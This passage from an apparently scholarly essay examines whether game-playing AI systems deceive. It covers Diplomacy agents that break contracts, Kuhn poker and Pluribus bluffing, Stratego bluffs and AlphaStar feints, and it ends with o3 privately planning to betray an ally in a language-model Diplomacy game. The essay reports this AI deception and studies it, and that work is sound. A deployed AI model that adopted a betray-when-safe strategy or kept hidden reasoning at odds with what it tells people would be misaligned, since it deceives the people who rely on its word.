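Kramár and colleagues next gave the honest programs two ways to respond. One type, the Binary Negotiator, refuses all further contracts with a player that has broken one with it. This considerably reduced the deviators' advantage, but deviators could still win more often when few players shunned them.

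The Sanctioning Agent goes further and tries to make the deviator lose. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, call it "an opponent with a grudge". For the rest of the game, it chooses the move with the highest value of:

own chance of winning − α × deviator's chance of winning

The team set α to 1, so lowering the deviator's chance of winning counts as much as raising the agent's own. Suppose one move gives England a 20% chance of winning and France 30%, and another gives them 17% and 22%. Before a betrayal, England would choose the first. After France has betrayed it, the first move scores −10 and the second −5, so England chooses the second, which lowers its own chance by three percentage points and France's by eight.

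This worked better than shunning. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered Conditional Deviators, a deviator won much less often than a Sanctioning Agent did. Only the player whose contract had been broken retaliated, so the result didn't depend on every player punishing the deviator. Sanctioning Agents also kept their own contracts, and because they behaved normally with honest players, they lost nothing against them.

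The Conditional Deviator was vulnerable, however, because it broke contracts for tiny gains early in the game and then faced hostile neighbours for the rest of it. So the team built a Learned Deviator, which keeps every contract until a turn when betrayal looks profitable and safe, and from then on behaves like a Conditional Deviator.

"Profitable" means that the immediate gain in its chance of winning exceeds a threshold. To judge safety, the program takes the strongest player with whom it has a contract and calculates:

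danger = the smaller of (that partner's chance of winning) and (the combined chance of all the other rivals)

If France has a 60% chance of winning, England 5% and the rest 35%, the danger is 5%, because England is too weak to do much about a betrayal. If England has 35% and the rest 5%, the danger is also 5%, because England is then France's only serious rival and would try to stop France anyway, so France has little to lose by provoking it. The program betrays its partner only if the danger is below a second threshold.

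The Learned Deviator "learned" only its two thresholds. The team tried a grid of values, with more than 40,000 games for each pair, and kept the pair that won most often against six Sanctioning Agents.

With the best settings, the program kept 99.8% of its peace contracts and 99.7% of the contracts that specified every move. Breaking the rest gained it little. With peace contracts, it won 1.7% more often than a Sanctioning Agent, or about 14.5% of games compared with 14.3% if every game has a single winner. With the other contracts, it won 1.0% more often.

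When the program broke a peace contract, it first did so on turn 82 on average, in games that averaged 101 turns. It won 53% of those games, but this doesn't show that betrayal caused the wins, because the program waited until betrayal was safe, and positions where betrayal is safe are often good ones anyway.

Kramár and colleagues point out that human players sometimes follow the same strategy. A program that follows it would score very well on a count of broken promises like the one for CICERO, but its honesty depends on its opponents. The team chose these thresholds for games against players that punish betrayal, and the earlier results suggest that frequent betrayal would work better against players that don't.

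### The limits of punishment

A Sanctioning Agent sometimes has to give up part of its own chance of winning to punish another player. If many players break contracts, it has to give up more, and an agent that could learn might stop punishing or begin to break contracts itself. Kramár and colleagues tested this and found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only close to an equilibrium, because a player could still gain slightly by changing its behaviour. They suggest that repeated games against the same opponents, or a system for tracking reputations, might make cooperation more stable.

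All the players were programs with the same frozen networks. Their contracts covered only one turn, and a move either satisfied the contract or didn't, so every breach was easy to identify. The promises in CICERO's games were often vague, conditional or about later turns, so an opponent might not be sure that CICERO had broken one.

The workers who bargained with Facebook's program could also punish it by refusing a deal, which left both sides with nothing. They often did, although it cost them points. The most aggressive version reached a deal in 94.4% of its negotiations with the imitator but only 57.2% of those with people. Lewis and colleagues say that people often preferred no deal to giving in to an uncompromising opponent, and that the imitator did not capture this well. The program had therefore trained against a partner that accepted its demands.

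But the workers could punish the program for repeating a demand only because they could see it doing so. They didn't know how much it valued each item, so they couldn't tell that the books it had asked for were worthless to it. DeepMind's sanctions worked because each player could compare a contract with the moves that followed, but there is no similar record to check for feigned interest.

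## Bluffing in poker

The strongest poker programs, Libratus and Pluribus, learned to bluff by playing against copies of themselves, with no human games to imitate and no aim except winning chips. Noam Brown, who later worked on CICERO, and Tuomas Sandholm built both at Carnegie Mellon University, Pluribus with Facebook. Both programs beat professionals. Their bluffing came from the aim of winning, whereas Facebook's bargaining program may have picked up its tactics from people, and DeepMind's researchers wrote the rules by which their Diplomacy agents broke contracts. It is harder to say whether a bluff deceives anyone.

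### Poker with three cards

*A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, a 1950 paper by the mathematician Harold Kuhn, presented a version of poker small enough to solve completely. Kuhn was responding to a view he said many people held, that poker was beyond mathematics because bluffing looks psychological.

Two players, Ann and Ben, each put one chip in the pot, the ante, and draw a card from a pack containing only a jack, a queen and a king. Ann acts first and can bet one more chip or pass. If she bets, Ben either calls by matching her chip or folds and loses his ante. If she passes, Ben can pass too, or he can bet, and then Ann has to call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins the pot.

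Some decisions are easy. Nobody should call with the jack, which can't win, or fold the king, which can't lose. Ann should pass with the queen, because if she bets, Ben will fold a jack and call with a king. The difficult decisions are how often to bet the jack and how often to call with the queen.

Suppose Ann bets the jack with probability *a* and the king with probability 3*a*. If Ben holds the queen, he knows that Ann has either the jack or the king, and before she acts the two are equally likely. After she bets, the probability that she has the king is:

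3a / (3a + a) = 3/4

The pot now contains three chips. If Ben calls, he wins them when Ann has the jack, and loses one more chip when she has the king:

1/4 × 3 − 3/4 × 1 = 0

Folding also gains him nothing from this point on, so the two choices are equally good for him. He should always call if Ann bluffs more often than this, and always fold if she bluffs less often.

Ben's choices constrain Ann in the same way. With the jack, she loses one chip if she passes. If she bets, she loses two chips to a king. Against a queen, she wins one chip if Ben folds and loses two if he calls. If he folds the queen with probability *f*, her average result from betting the jack is:

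1/2 × (−2) + 1/2 × (f × 1 − (1 − f) × 2) = 3f/2 − 2

This equals −1, the result of passing, when *f* is 2/3. So Ben should call with the queen a third of the time. If he folded more often, Ann would gain by betting every jack, and if he folded less often, she should never bluff.

Similar reasoning gives the rest of the equilibrium:

| Decision | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann opens with a bet | *a* | never | 3*a* |
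| Ann passes, then calls Ben's bet | never | *a* + 1/3 | always |
| Ben bets after Ann passes | 1/3 | never | always |
| Ben calls Ann's bet | never | 1/3 | always |

The value of *a* can be anything from 0 to 1/3, since 3*a* can't be more than 1. Whatever Ann chooses in that range, she loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. Kuhn thinks this is plausibly because she has to act first.

### What it costs never to bluff

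In equilibrium, Ann gains nothing from the bluff itself, since the jack loses one chip on average whether she bets it or passes. She gains when she has the king. Ben sometimes calls her bets with the queen, and he does so only because some of those bets are bluffs. If she bets every king and no jacks, and Ben knows this, he will fold every queen. Her king then earns one chip instead of its usual average of 7/6. She has the king in a third of hands, so this costs her:

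1/3 × (7/6 − 1) = 1/18

That doubles her average loss, even if she plays her queens as well as possible.

Ann can avoid bluffing by setting *a* to zero, and she still loses the same 1/18 of a chip per hand as with her other good strategies. She then passes with every card, including the king, and calls with the king if Ben bets. Kuhn calls this underbidding, which hides a strong hand instead of faking one. Ben's only optimal strategy includes bluffing with a third of his jacks when Ann passes. If he never does, he goes from winning 1/18 of a chip per hand to losing 1/18.

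Kuhn also varied the size of the bet. Ann has to bluff as well when it is smaller than the ante, and neither player bluffs when it is twice the ante. If Ann always passes and folds every queen when Ben bets, bluffing with the jack improves Ben's result by two antes when she has the queen and worsens it by one bet when she has the king. These cancel out if the bet is twice the ante, so he gains nothing by bluffing even though she always folds the queen. The same training procedure, with the same goal of winning chips, could therefore produce a program that bluffs or one that doesn't, depending on the size of the bet.

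### Is Ben deceived?

Suppose Ann bets with the jack and Ben has the queen. Her bet raises his probability that she has the king from 1/2 to 3/4, which is further from the truth. He folds the winning card two times in three.

Over many hands, though, his estimate is right, because of every four bets he faces with the queen, three come from a king and one from a jack. He couldn't improve on it without seeing Ann's card.

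How the definitions classify the bluff depends partly on which of these facts they consider. By Fallis and Lewis's measure, the bluff misleads Ben because it moves his probabilities away from the truth, whereas a defence in the earlier war game conveyed nothing. But they also require that the benefit of misleading explain why the sender keeps doing it. Bluffing improves Ann's average result from −1 to 0 when Ben has the queen, but worsens it from −1 to −2 when he has the king. She can't tell which he has, so the gain and the loss cancel out. If she also bets her kings, her reason to keep bluffing is that it leads Ben to call some of those bets. So the bluff meets this condition more clearly as part of a strategy than as a single act.

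The bet is deceptive by Sobel's definition, because passing would have made Ben more confident that Ann had the jack. If she always bets when she has the king, passing would have made him certain of it.

On Ward's account, Ben believes that Ann has the king if he acts as he would if he had seen that card, and would have acted differently if he had seen the jack. This is true when he folds but not when he calls. Oddly, then, the same bluff deceives him only when he folds, although his estimate is 3/4 either way and he chooses at random. When he folds, the condition on intent also seems to hold, because Ann would not have needed to bet if he had been certain to give up the pot anyway.

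On the traditional definition, Ann deceives Ben only if he has a false belief. A player who thinks there is a three-in-four chance that Ann has the king, and calls a third of the time, arguably doesn't believe that she has it, only that she probably does.

Park and colleagues' definition depends on whether the false beliefs are systematic. Ann bluffs regularly to win chips, but because her bluffs follow a pattern, Ben can allow for them. She regularly misleads him about the card in her hand but not about how often her bets are bluffs, so whether she meets the definition depends on which belief is relevant.

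All of this assumes that Ben knows how often Ann bluffs. Suppose instead that he thinks a quarter of her bets are bluffs but is too cautious to ever call with the queen. Ann then does best to bet every jack, which cuts her average loss with that card from one chip to half a chip. Even if she also bets every king, half the bets he faces with the queen will be bluffs, twice as many as he thinks. This is a much clearer case of systematic deception, because his beliefs are now wrong on average as well as in the individual hand, and Ann profits from his mistake. A program that studied its opponents and adjusted to their weaknesses might learn to deceive in this way, but Libratus and Pluribus mostly did not work like that.

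### How Libratus and Pluribus learned to bluff

Both programs learned through counterfactual regret minimisation. The program plays a hand against copies of itself, then calculates how much better or worse it would have done with each alternative to each of its decisions. It keeps a running total of these differences, called regrets, and chooses actions with higher regret more often in later hands.

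Kuhn's game shows how this can lead to bluffing. Suppose all the copies begin by acting at random. A first player who bets the jack loses half a chip on average, because a random opponent folds half the time, even with the king. Passing loses 1.25 chips on average, partly because the first player, also acting at random, sometimes calls a later bet. The program therefore begins to bet the jack more often, without needing to be told what a bluff is. As the copies learn to call with the king and with some of their queens, bluffing becomes less profitable and the program bluffs less. In two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss, the average of the strategies it has played approaches an equilibrium.

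In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player (heads-up) Texas hold'em against four professionals over 20 days. It won by an average of almost $15 a hand, with the larger of the two compulsory opening bets set at $100. The chips had no cash value, but the professionals competed for shares of a $200,000 prize pool. Brown and Sandholm (2017) describe bluffing as "a necessary feature in any competitive poker strategy", but add that bluffing all the time would be a bad strategy. In Kuhn's original game, only the second player has to bluff, but the first player can avoid it only by never opening the betting with a strong hand.

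Both developers answered questions on Reddit as No-Limit-AI (2017), in *Science AMA Series*, and said that Libratus used its own cards, the shared cards and the betting in the current hand. It ignored its opponents' cards from earlier hands, even those they had shown, and how long they took to act. The developers thought it was more important for Libratus to avoid giving away information about itself, and they gave never bluffing as an example of a habit that would do so.

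Libratus collected one kind of information about its opponents, the bet sizes they used most, and each night it calculated better responses to some of them. Brown and Sandholm say this was mainly a way to find gaps in its own strategy, and that "to a first approximation" Libratus did not try to exploit its opponents' mistakes.

Pluribus brought these methods to six-player hold'em. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm estimate that computing its basic strategy cost about $144. With more than two players, the method no longer guarantees an equilibrium, and even an equilibrium strategy can lose, so they judged Pluribus by its results. It played 10,000 hands against a group of 13 professionals, five of whom played each day. It won about $5 a hand at the same stakes, after a statistical correction for luck. They estimate that a player with no real advantage would have done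 this well less than 3% of the time.

During a game, Pluribus works out its bluffs in three steps. First, it calculates how likely it would have been to reach the current position with each hand it could hold. Then it calculates how it would act with each of those hands, mixing strong and weak hands so that its bets don't reveal which it has. It looks up the action for its actual hand only after this.

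The first step is relevant to deception because it gives the probabilities that a well-informed opponent would assign to Pluribus's cards. Unlike Facebook's bargaining program, Pluribus has something close to an estimate of what its opponents should believe, and it chooses its bets so that knowing these probabilities helps them as little as possible. It doesn't estimate what a particular opponent actually believes. Brown and Sandholm write that it plays a fixed strategy and doesn't adapt to the tendencies it observes in its opponents.

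Darren Elias, one of the professionals, thought its main strength was this ability to mix its play at random. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019), he says that people try to do the same but most can't do it consistently. According to Portside's *Hold ’Em or Fold ’Em?*, a republished New York Times report, he found that an early version bluffed too often, and the researchers modified and retrained it after hearing suggestions from him and other players. So human criticism may have influenced how much the final version bluffed, although the bluffs themselves came from self-play.

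### "It's really about math"

Brown told the Wall Street Journal that bluffing is "really about math", although people think of it as a very human ability that depends on looking into the other person's eyes (Hernandez, 2019, *Computers Can Now Bluff Like a Poker Champ. Better, Actually*). Facebook AI (2019) explains that if a player never bluffs, opponents will know to fold whenever that player makes a big bet, which is also why players bluff in Kuhn's game.

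This explains where the bluffs come from, but it doesn't settle whether they are deceptive, because a fraudster could also calculate how often to cheat. Sandholm told the same newspaper that a poker player has to think about "whether your adversary is trying to deceive you". He was talking about opponents in general, but it would be strange to call a bet on a weak hand deceptive when a human makes it and not when a program makes it for the same reason.

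Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table* goes further and says, in the journalist's words rather than Brown's, that Pluribus "doesn't see bluffing as a lie". Nothing in the program's design distinguishes lies from other actions, so it can't judge whether a bluff is a lie.

### One filmed hand

Park and colleagues include Pluribus among the AI systems that have learned to deceive. Their evidence is a Carnegie Mellon University video in which Pluribus makes a large bet without the best cards and the professionals fold. They also write in their preprint that bluffing helped Pluribus become the first AI system to reach superhuman performance in heads-up hold'em. This is a mistake, because Pluribus's achievement was in the six-player game, and Libratus had already beaten professionals heads-up two years earlier.

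The mistake doesn't affect the argument much, and nobody disputes that Pluribus bluffs. The bigger problem is that a single successful bluff can't show whether its opponents systematically had false beliefs, which depends on all the hands with which Pluribus would have made the same bet.

Hernandez describes one example. Pluribus held the ace and two of clubs, and by the last round of betting it had nothing better than its ace. Its remaining opponent, Linus Loeliger, had a pair of kings. With $7,200 in the pot, Pluribus bet its last $6,550, and Loeliger folded a hand that would have won.

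Loeliger would have had to pay $6,550 to win the $13,750 then in the pot. By the same arithmetic as in Kuhn's game, calling breaks even if the probability of a bluff is:

6,550 / (13,750 + 6,550) ≈ 0.32

This hand alone can't show whether Loeliger had a false belief about how Pluribus played. If Pluribus bluffed with just under a third of the hands it would have bet this way, Loeliger lost nothing on average by folding, and he may have judged the odds perfectly. But if it bluffed with half of them, he should have called, and may have folded because he misjudged how it played.

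Pluribus calculates its action for every possible hand before it bets, so its developers could compare its bluffs with its strong bets in this position. Outsiders can't easily make this comparison because Brown and Sandholm published only an outline of the algorithms. They withheld the code because people play poker for money and could misuse it.

The professionals may not always have known what Pluribus's bets meant. Michael Gagliano, another of the players, said that it made several plays "that humans simply are not making at all", especially in the sizes of its bets. An opponent who had never seen such a bet could only guess how often it was a bluff. But the professionals had thousands of hands to learn from, and each player kept the same alias throughout, so they could track one another's habits. Pluribus may have won chips when they guessed wrong, but it did not choose its bluffs based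 on those guesses.

### Does consent make a difference?

Many people would say a bluff isn't deception, because everyone at the table has agreed to a game that includes bluffing and because a bet doesn't assert anything. Albert Carr made the first point famous in a 1968 Harvard Business Review essay that compared business to poker. He argued that a falsehood stops being one when everyone understands that nobody expects the truth.

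Don Fallis argues in *What is Lying* that people lie only if they say something they believe to be false while thinking that a conversational norm against doing so applies. A poker player who says "I have a king" in the middle of a hand might not be lying, because that norm arguably doesn't apply there. Pluribus more clearly doesn't lie under this definition, because it makes no statements.

But this only shows that a bluff isn't a lie. In *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, Carson requires an insincere statement for lying but not for deception, so a bet can deceive without asserting anything. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book established game theory, gave two motives for bluffing: to create a false impression of strength when weak, and a false impression of weakness when strong. Ann's bluffs in Kuhn's game can serve both purposes, since they sometimes make Ben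 fold the better card and also make him suspicious enough to call when she bets with a king.

Consent is more relevant to whether a bluff is wrong than to whether it is deception. A boxer agrees to the risk of being punched, so an opponent who lands a punch has done nothing wrong, but the boxer has still been punched. *The Moral Poker Face* similarly describes bluffing as "essentially nothing more than a type of deception", which is permissible in poker and sometimes even required.

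The comparison with boxing is imperfect because expecting a bluff makes it less misleading, whereas agreeing to a punch doesn't soften it. Ben gives the king a probability of 3/4 rather than 1 because he knows that Ann sometimes bluffs, and this knowledge makes his estimate accurate over many hands. So the consent argument has some force even on the question of deception, as long as the players know roughly how often to expect a bluff. Expecting bluffs doesn't remove the deception in a single hand, though, because Ann would have no reason to bluff if Ben ignored her bet completely.

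The professionals who played Pluribus had agreed to compete against a poker program and knew it might bluff. CICERO's league opponents didn't know they were playing against a program, so consent excuses more of what Pluribus did than what CICERO did.

Bluffing may be harder to excuse outside poker. László Mérő argues that it is also permissible in everyday life. *The Moral Poker Face* criticises his argument, partly because people in everyday life don't know that bluffing is part of the game. This objection could apply to some of the developers' intended uses. Carnegie Mellon University reports that Sandholm founded one company to apply his laboratory's methods to gaming, business and medicine, and another to apply them to defence and intelligence. A military opponent expects to be misled, but a supplier who negotiates with a program that uses these methods may not know that its offers could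 be bluffs.

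## Hidden pieces in Stratego and feints in StarCraft

The Stratego programs DeepNash and Ataraxos both learned to bluff through self-play, with no human games to copy. Neither has a component that estimates what its opponent believes, so it is hard to say whether they intend to mislead. The claim that AlphaStar feinted in StarCraft II is much weaker, because its published support is essentially one news article.

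### How DeepNash learned to play

*Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash as "model-free", meaning that it doesn't explicitly try to work out which pieces its opponent has. It also doesn't search through possible future moves. A neural network gives each move a probability based on the position, and the program chooses at random using those probabilities. Any skill at bluffing therefore has to come from training.

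Simple self-play can cycle between strategies in a game like this. If the program learns to threaten strong pieces with weak ones, its copies learn to stand and fight. Empty threats then stop working, so the program gives them up, and its copies learn to run away again. DeepMind's training method, Regularised Nash Dynamics, damps these cycles by penalising the program for straying too far from a reference strategy. Once play settles down, the resulting strategy becomes the new reference, and training continues. Repeating this steers the program towards an equilibrium where, as in poker, some threats are real and some are bluffs.

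DeepNash won more than 97% of its games against the best earlier Stratego programs. Against people on Gravon, it won 42 of the 50 games that DeepMind counted. Sokota and colleagues, who built Ataraxos, give several reasons to discount the Gravon result. Most players had left Gravon by April 2022, when the games took place, and DeepNash's opponents there were well below the top human level. They didn't know that they were playing a program, or that its strategy was fixed, so they had no reason to look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, and its losses included games against most of the highest-ranked players it met.

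The Gravon players' ignorance also matters for judging the bluffs, because they had little chance to learn how often this opponent's threats were empty.

### Hiding strong pieces

Most Stratego pieces have a rank from 2 (Scout) to 10 (Marshal), and the higher rank wins a fight. The main exception is the Spy, which loses to almost everything but captures the 10 if it attacks first. Every fight reveals both pieces, so even the winner gives away information. If a hidden 9 takes a 6, the opponent loses a piece but now knows where the 9 is and can keep weaker pieces away from it. Popular Science's *Here’s how a new AI mastered the tricky game of Stratego* reports that DeepNash could trade off taking pieces against concealing its own.

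In one game against a human, DeepNash gave up a 7, an 8 and some other pieces early, while the human kept every piece ranked 7 or above. DeepNash was behind on pieces, but the fights had revealed the human's 10, 9, one 8 and two 7s, and DeepNash's most important pieces were still hidden. It estimated its chance of winning at 70%, and it won.

As Perolat and colleagues describe it, this was concealment. DeepNash gave up pieces to learn about its opponent's, and kept its own hidden without suggesting anything false. The human didn't know where DeepNash's 10 was, but had no particular reason to form a false belief about its position.

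Concealment in Stratego can become misleading, though, because a piece's stillness is evidence about what it is. Bombs and the Flag can't move, so an opponent may start to treat a piece that has stood still for a hundred turns as a Bomb. If the piece is really the 10, the opponent's estimate has become less accurate. How much the opponent should adjust that estimate depends on how often the player leaves strong pieces unmoved. DeepNash also varies its starting arrangements, which stops opponents from finding patterns over several games.

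### A Scout that behaved like a Marshal

In another of DeepMind's examples, DeepNash bluffed by chasing the human opponent's 8 with an unidentified Scout. The 8 was already known, so the chasing piece looked as if it could beat it. Only a 9 or a 10 can do that, and DeepNash had already lost its 9. The human decided that the piece was probably the 10 and tried to lead it into an ambush by the Spy, but the Spy lost to the Scout.

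DeepNash risked only a minor piece. In return, it removed the one enemy piece that could attack its real 10 and beat it.

The ambush makes sense only if the human thought there was a good chance that the piece was the 10, because a Spy is almost useless in a fight against anything else. The chance didn't have to be above one half, since a player might reasonably risk a Spy on a one-in-three chance of removing the strongest enemy piece. Either way, the chase moved the human's estimate away from the truth, and DeepNash gained from it. That meets most of Fallis and Lewis's requirements, provided that this gain explains why DeepNash makes such moves.

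As with Pluribus's filmed hand, one game can't show whether the human was also wrong about how DeepNash generally plays. DeepMind published videos of four full games against people, too few to estimate how often DeepNash's chasing pieces were weak.

### Intent without a model of beliefs

According to Popular Science, DeepNash's developers caution that "deception" and "bluff" may refer to mental states DeepNash can't have. A more specific version of this worry is that it can't intend a human opponent to mistake a Scout for a 10, because it has nothing that represents what the opponent thinks.

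Ward's definition of intent requires only that the outcome be the reason for the choice, and training could make it so without such a representation. DeepNash became more likely to chase with a weak piece during training because doing so tended to lead to wins. This may have worked because the copy it played against responded as if the piece were strong, by retreating or exposing its Spy. DeepNash's network might also have learned to track what opponents are likely to infer, since this would help it predict who will win, but we can't establish that from its moves alone.

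Chasing could also have been useful for other reasons, such as driving the 8 away from a piece it was protecting or provoking the opponent into revealing a nearby piece. To find out whether the false impression matters, researchers could train one copy of the program against ordinary opponents and another against opponents that draw no inferences from how a piece moves. These opponents would rule out Bombs and the Flag once a piece had moved, but would otherwise treat it as equally likely to be any piece not yet accounted for.

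At the start of a game, only two of a player's 33 movable pieces outrank an 8. An opponent that inferred nothing from the chase would therefore usually turn and capture the chasing piece with the 8. If the program stopped chasing with Scouts when trained against such opponents, but kept doing it when trained against ordinary ones, the opponents' inferences made the move worthwhile.

Testing the finished program against this kind of opponent wouldn't be enough. DeepNash's strategy is fixed after training, so it would keep bluffing at the same rate no matter how often the bluffs failed.

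Researchers can still test a finished program by changing the position. For example, they could take the position in which the Scout chased the 8 and change it only so that the opponent has already seen DeepNash's 10 elsewhere on the board. The Scout is still unidentified, but the opponent can no longer mistake it for a 10. If DeepNash stops chasing, its choice depends on the opponent being able to make that mistake; if it chases just as often, it doesn't. Revealing the Scout would be less informative, because it would test only whether the chase works better when the opponent doesn't know what the piece is.

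Exposing the 10 also changes the game in other ways, since the opponent can now target it with the Spy. Researchers would need to compare many such pairs of positions, including some where they reveal a different strong piece. A clear difference would be good evidence of intent in Ward's sense, but it wouldn't show that DeepNash has a concept of belief, which seems to be what the developers are cautious about.

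Testing DeepNash itself may no longer be possible. Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind for a match between DeepNash and Ataraxos, and DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked. The code for Ataraxos is public, and training it cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million or more for DeepNash.

### What Ataraxos adds

Ataraxos, the program that beat the champion Pim Niemeijer, uses one network to arrange its pieces and another to move them. Early in training, a penalty kept both networks' choices fairly random, and the developers gradually reduced it. When they reduced it too quickly, the program improved fast at first but then became predictable and often easy to exploit.

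Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos has what its developers call a belief network, which estimates which pieces the opponent has, not what the opponent believes about Ataraxos's pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos uses this network to generate possible versions of the opponent's army. It then tries out candidate moves against them, with its move network playing both sides for the next 40 moves, and becomes more likely to choose the moves that turn out well. In the match against Niemeijer, it simulated 1,000 continuations for each move, which took a little over a second.

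This search brings Ataraxos closer to intending a bluff than DeepNash was. The move network learned to play without seeing the other side's hidden pieces, so the simulated opponent can be fooled just as a real one can. If a Scout chases an 8 in the simulations and the 8 keeps running away, the chase scores well and Ataraxos becomes more likely to play it. The simulated opponent's mistake affects the choice of that particular move, whereas with DeepNash an opponent's mistake could only have affected training.

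But a program doesn't need this search to play well in a game that depends on bluffing. Sokota and colleagues also built a version for Barrage, a form of Stratego with eight pieces on each side. They say Barrage requires more bluffing and more sandbagging (playing a strong piece as if it were weak). They first tested the move network without the search or the belief network. It won 50-game series against three of the world's four top-ranked players, by 29 wins to 17, 36 to 12, and 26 to 21, with the remaining games drawn. Niemeijer, who played the closest series, lost another 50-game series to the version with search by 31 to 14.

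Another experiment gives some idea of how much players reveal by the way they move. The developers replaced the program's belief network in standard Stratego with one that assumed the opponent moved at random, so that a chase no longer suggested a strong piece. The program's rating fell from 2218 to 2148. By the usual formula, the original version should score about 60% against the weakened one, although the ratings' margins of error overlap slightly. If inferences from movement help a player, the opponent can also gain by encouraging false ones. The weakened version could be a starting point for the opponents in the training experiment, but its move network would also have to be changed so that it no longer makes these inferences.

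The direct evidence that Ataraxos bluffs comes from people who played it or watched it. They observed that it used some bluffs less often than humans do and tried others that humans consider too risky. They found its pieces hard to identify from their movements, and some said its opponents always seemed to do what it wanted. Sokota and colleagues don't count the bluffs, but they have published the records of the 20 games against Niemeijer, so others could count how often an unidentified piece threatened a stronger one, and how often the threat was real.

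Niemeijer was in a much better position to resist these bluffs than DeepNash's opponents on Gravon. He knew he was playing a program that would not adapt to him, and he had three weeks to look for weaknesses. Max Roelofs, three times runner-up at the world championship, says margins between top players are very thin, which makes Ataraxos's 15 wins to Niemeijer's one remarkable. If Ataraxos's bluffs had worked only because people didn't expect them, Niemeijer should have been able to adjust and do better. Twenty games may not be enough to learn how often an opponent makes a particular bluff, but the result suggests Ataraxos's bluffs were balanced, as good poker bluffs are.

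### Where the AlphaStar claim comes from

Park and colleagues write that AlphaStar's "game data demonstrate" that it learned to feint. They describe it sending forces to an area as a distraction, with no intention of attacking there. They don't identify a game or a moment when this happened. Their only source for the claim is a 2019 Vox article by Kelsey Piper, *StarCraft is a deep, complicated war strategy game*.

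Vox published that news report within a day of a broadcast on 24 January 2019 in which DeepMind presented AlphaStar's matches against two professionals, before outsiders had much time to study the games. A journalist may well have seen or heard about a movement that looked like a feint, but reporting it is not the same as analyzing what the program was doing.

DeepMind's announcement of the results, *AlphaStar* (2019), doesn't mention feints. It reports that AlphaStar beat Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz 5–0 each, and that Komincz then won an exhibition game against a newer version. It describes some tactics that appeared in training, such as very early attacks and sacrificing two units to disrupt an opponent's economy. The announcement links to replays of the matches, so readers can check the claim about feints, but Park and colleagues don't report checking them.

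They also write that these deceptive abilities helped AlphaStar defeat 99.8% of active players, but that figure belongs to a later version of the program. DeepMind (2019) explained in October that it trained the later agents by imitation of human games and then new self-play, without building on agents from earlier experiments. An article from January therefore can't show that these agents feinted, let alone that feinting helped them win.

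### A feint or an abandoned attack?

Suppose AlphaStar's army moves towards the enemy's northern base, turns round, and attacks the southern base a minute later. This is a feint if AlphaStar planned it from the start, but not if it meant to attack in the north until it saw too many defenders, or went north to find out how many there were. It also isn't a feint if AlphaStar set out without a firm plan, as a sensible player might, and attacked whichever base turned out to be weaker. The army moves in the same way in all these cases.

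Wünsch later praised AlphaStar's ability to judge its position, saying in comments published by DeepMind (2019) that it "knows exactly when to engage or disengage". He was talking about its play in general, but a program that is good at calling off bad attacks will often appear to feint.

A replay can narrow down the possibilities. For the move to be a feint, the opponent must have been able to see the army, since a movement hidden by the fog of war can't distract anyone. It would also help to know whether AlphaStar turned back just after discovering strong defences. The best evidence for a feint would be a second force that set off for the south before the first turned back, especially if the first stayed in view without attacking while the defenders moved north. Even then, AlphaStar might have planned two real attacks and abandoned one.

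Researchers can compare CICERO's messages with the intent behind them. The nearest equivalent in AlphaStar may be the network's forecast, described by DeepMind, of the expected sequence of actions for the rest of the game. If researchers could recover the forecast from the moment the army set off, a predicted attack in the north would suggest that AlphaStar later changed its plan, while a predicted withdrawal would suggest a feint. They could also restart the game from that moment many times and vary the defender's actions. If the army attacked whenever the northern base was weakly defended, it probably wasn't sent just as a distraction.

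Even if AlphaStar feinted, that wouldn't show that it learned to do so by training to win. Unlike DeepNash and Ataraxos, it first learned by imitating human games, and human players feint too. Komincz remarked on its "very human style of gameplay". After the imitation stage, DeepMind trained its agents against one another, which could have made feints more or less common depending on whether they helped. As with Facebook's bargaining program, comparing AlphaStar's behavior before and after this stage, here by counting feints, would help to separate the effects of imitation and training to win.

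There is also no evidence that feints were important to AlphaStar's wins. Many observers thought it beat the professionals because it could control its units faster and more accurately than any human. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) mostly agrees, though he thinks the comparison is harder than it looks. DeepMind instead credited better decisions about both overall strategy and individual units.

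AlphaStar may well have feinted, since feints are useful in StarCraft and it had many human examples to learn from. But the published evidence doesn't establish that it did, and a newer program might be easier to study. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent to play another real-time war game with hidden information, rewarding it only for winning. They also released a fast simulator that others could use to test for feints.

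## Language models told to win games of negotiation and hidden roles

DeepNash and AlphaStar never explained their moves, so researchers can only infer from their play whether they bluffed or feinted. General language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, provide more evidence. In recent experiments, researchers give such a model the rules of a game and tell it to win, without training it for that game. The model writes out its reasoning, which the other players can't see, and researchers can compare that reasoning with what the model tells the players.

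CICERO's recorded intents list moves, but not what another player believes or why CICERO sends a particular message. A language model playing France, by contrast, might write, "England trusts me, so its coast will be open", which would be direct evidence of the purpose that Ward's definition requires. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the written reasoning influenced the move.

### A false ally and its diary

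In June 2025, the media company Every launched a version of Diplomacy for language models. The project page, *AI Diplomacy*, lists 18 models. Seven play at a time, and each can send up to five messages before every set of orders. The game permits deception but doesn't require it, and Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?* (2025) calls cooperation and betrayal "equally valid strategies".

In one game, OpenAI's o3 played Italy and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro played Germany. According to Every, o3 told Germany they were allies while secretly arranging Germany's downfall. Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy?* (2025), apparently describing the same game, reports that o3 wrote in its private diary that it had deliberately misled Germany and was prepared to "exploit German collapse".

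If the diary is accurate, o3 lied on the traditional definition, because it claimed an alliance that it believed was false and wanted Germany to believe in it. That makes this a clearer case than CICERO's promise about the North Sea. Ward's conditions also hold if o3 made the claim to influence what Germany did. Every says that o3 kept up different false stories for different players over more than 40 game years, which is the kind of pattern that the signalling account and Park and colleagues' definition require.

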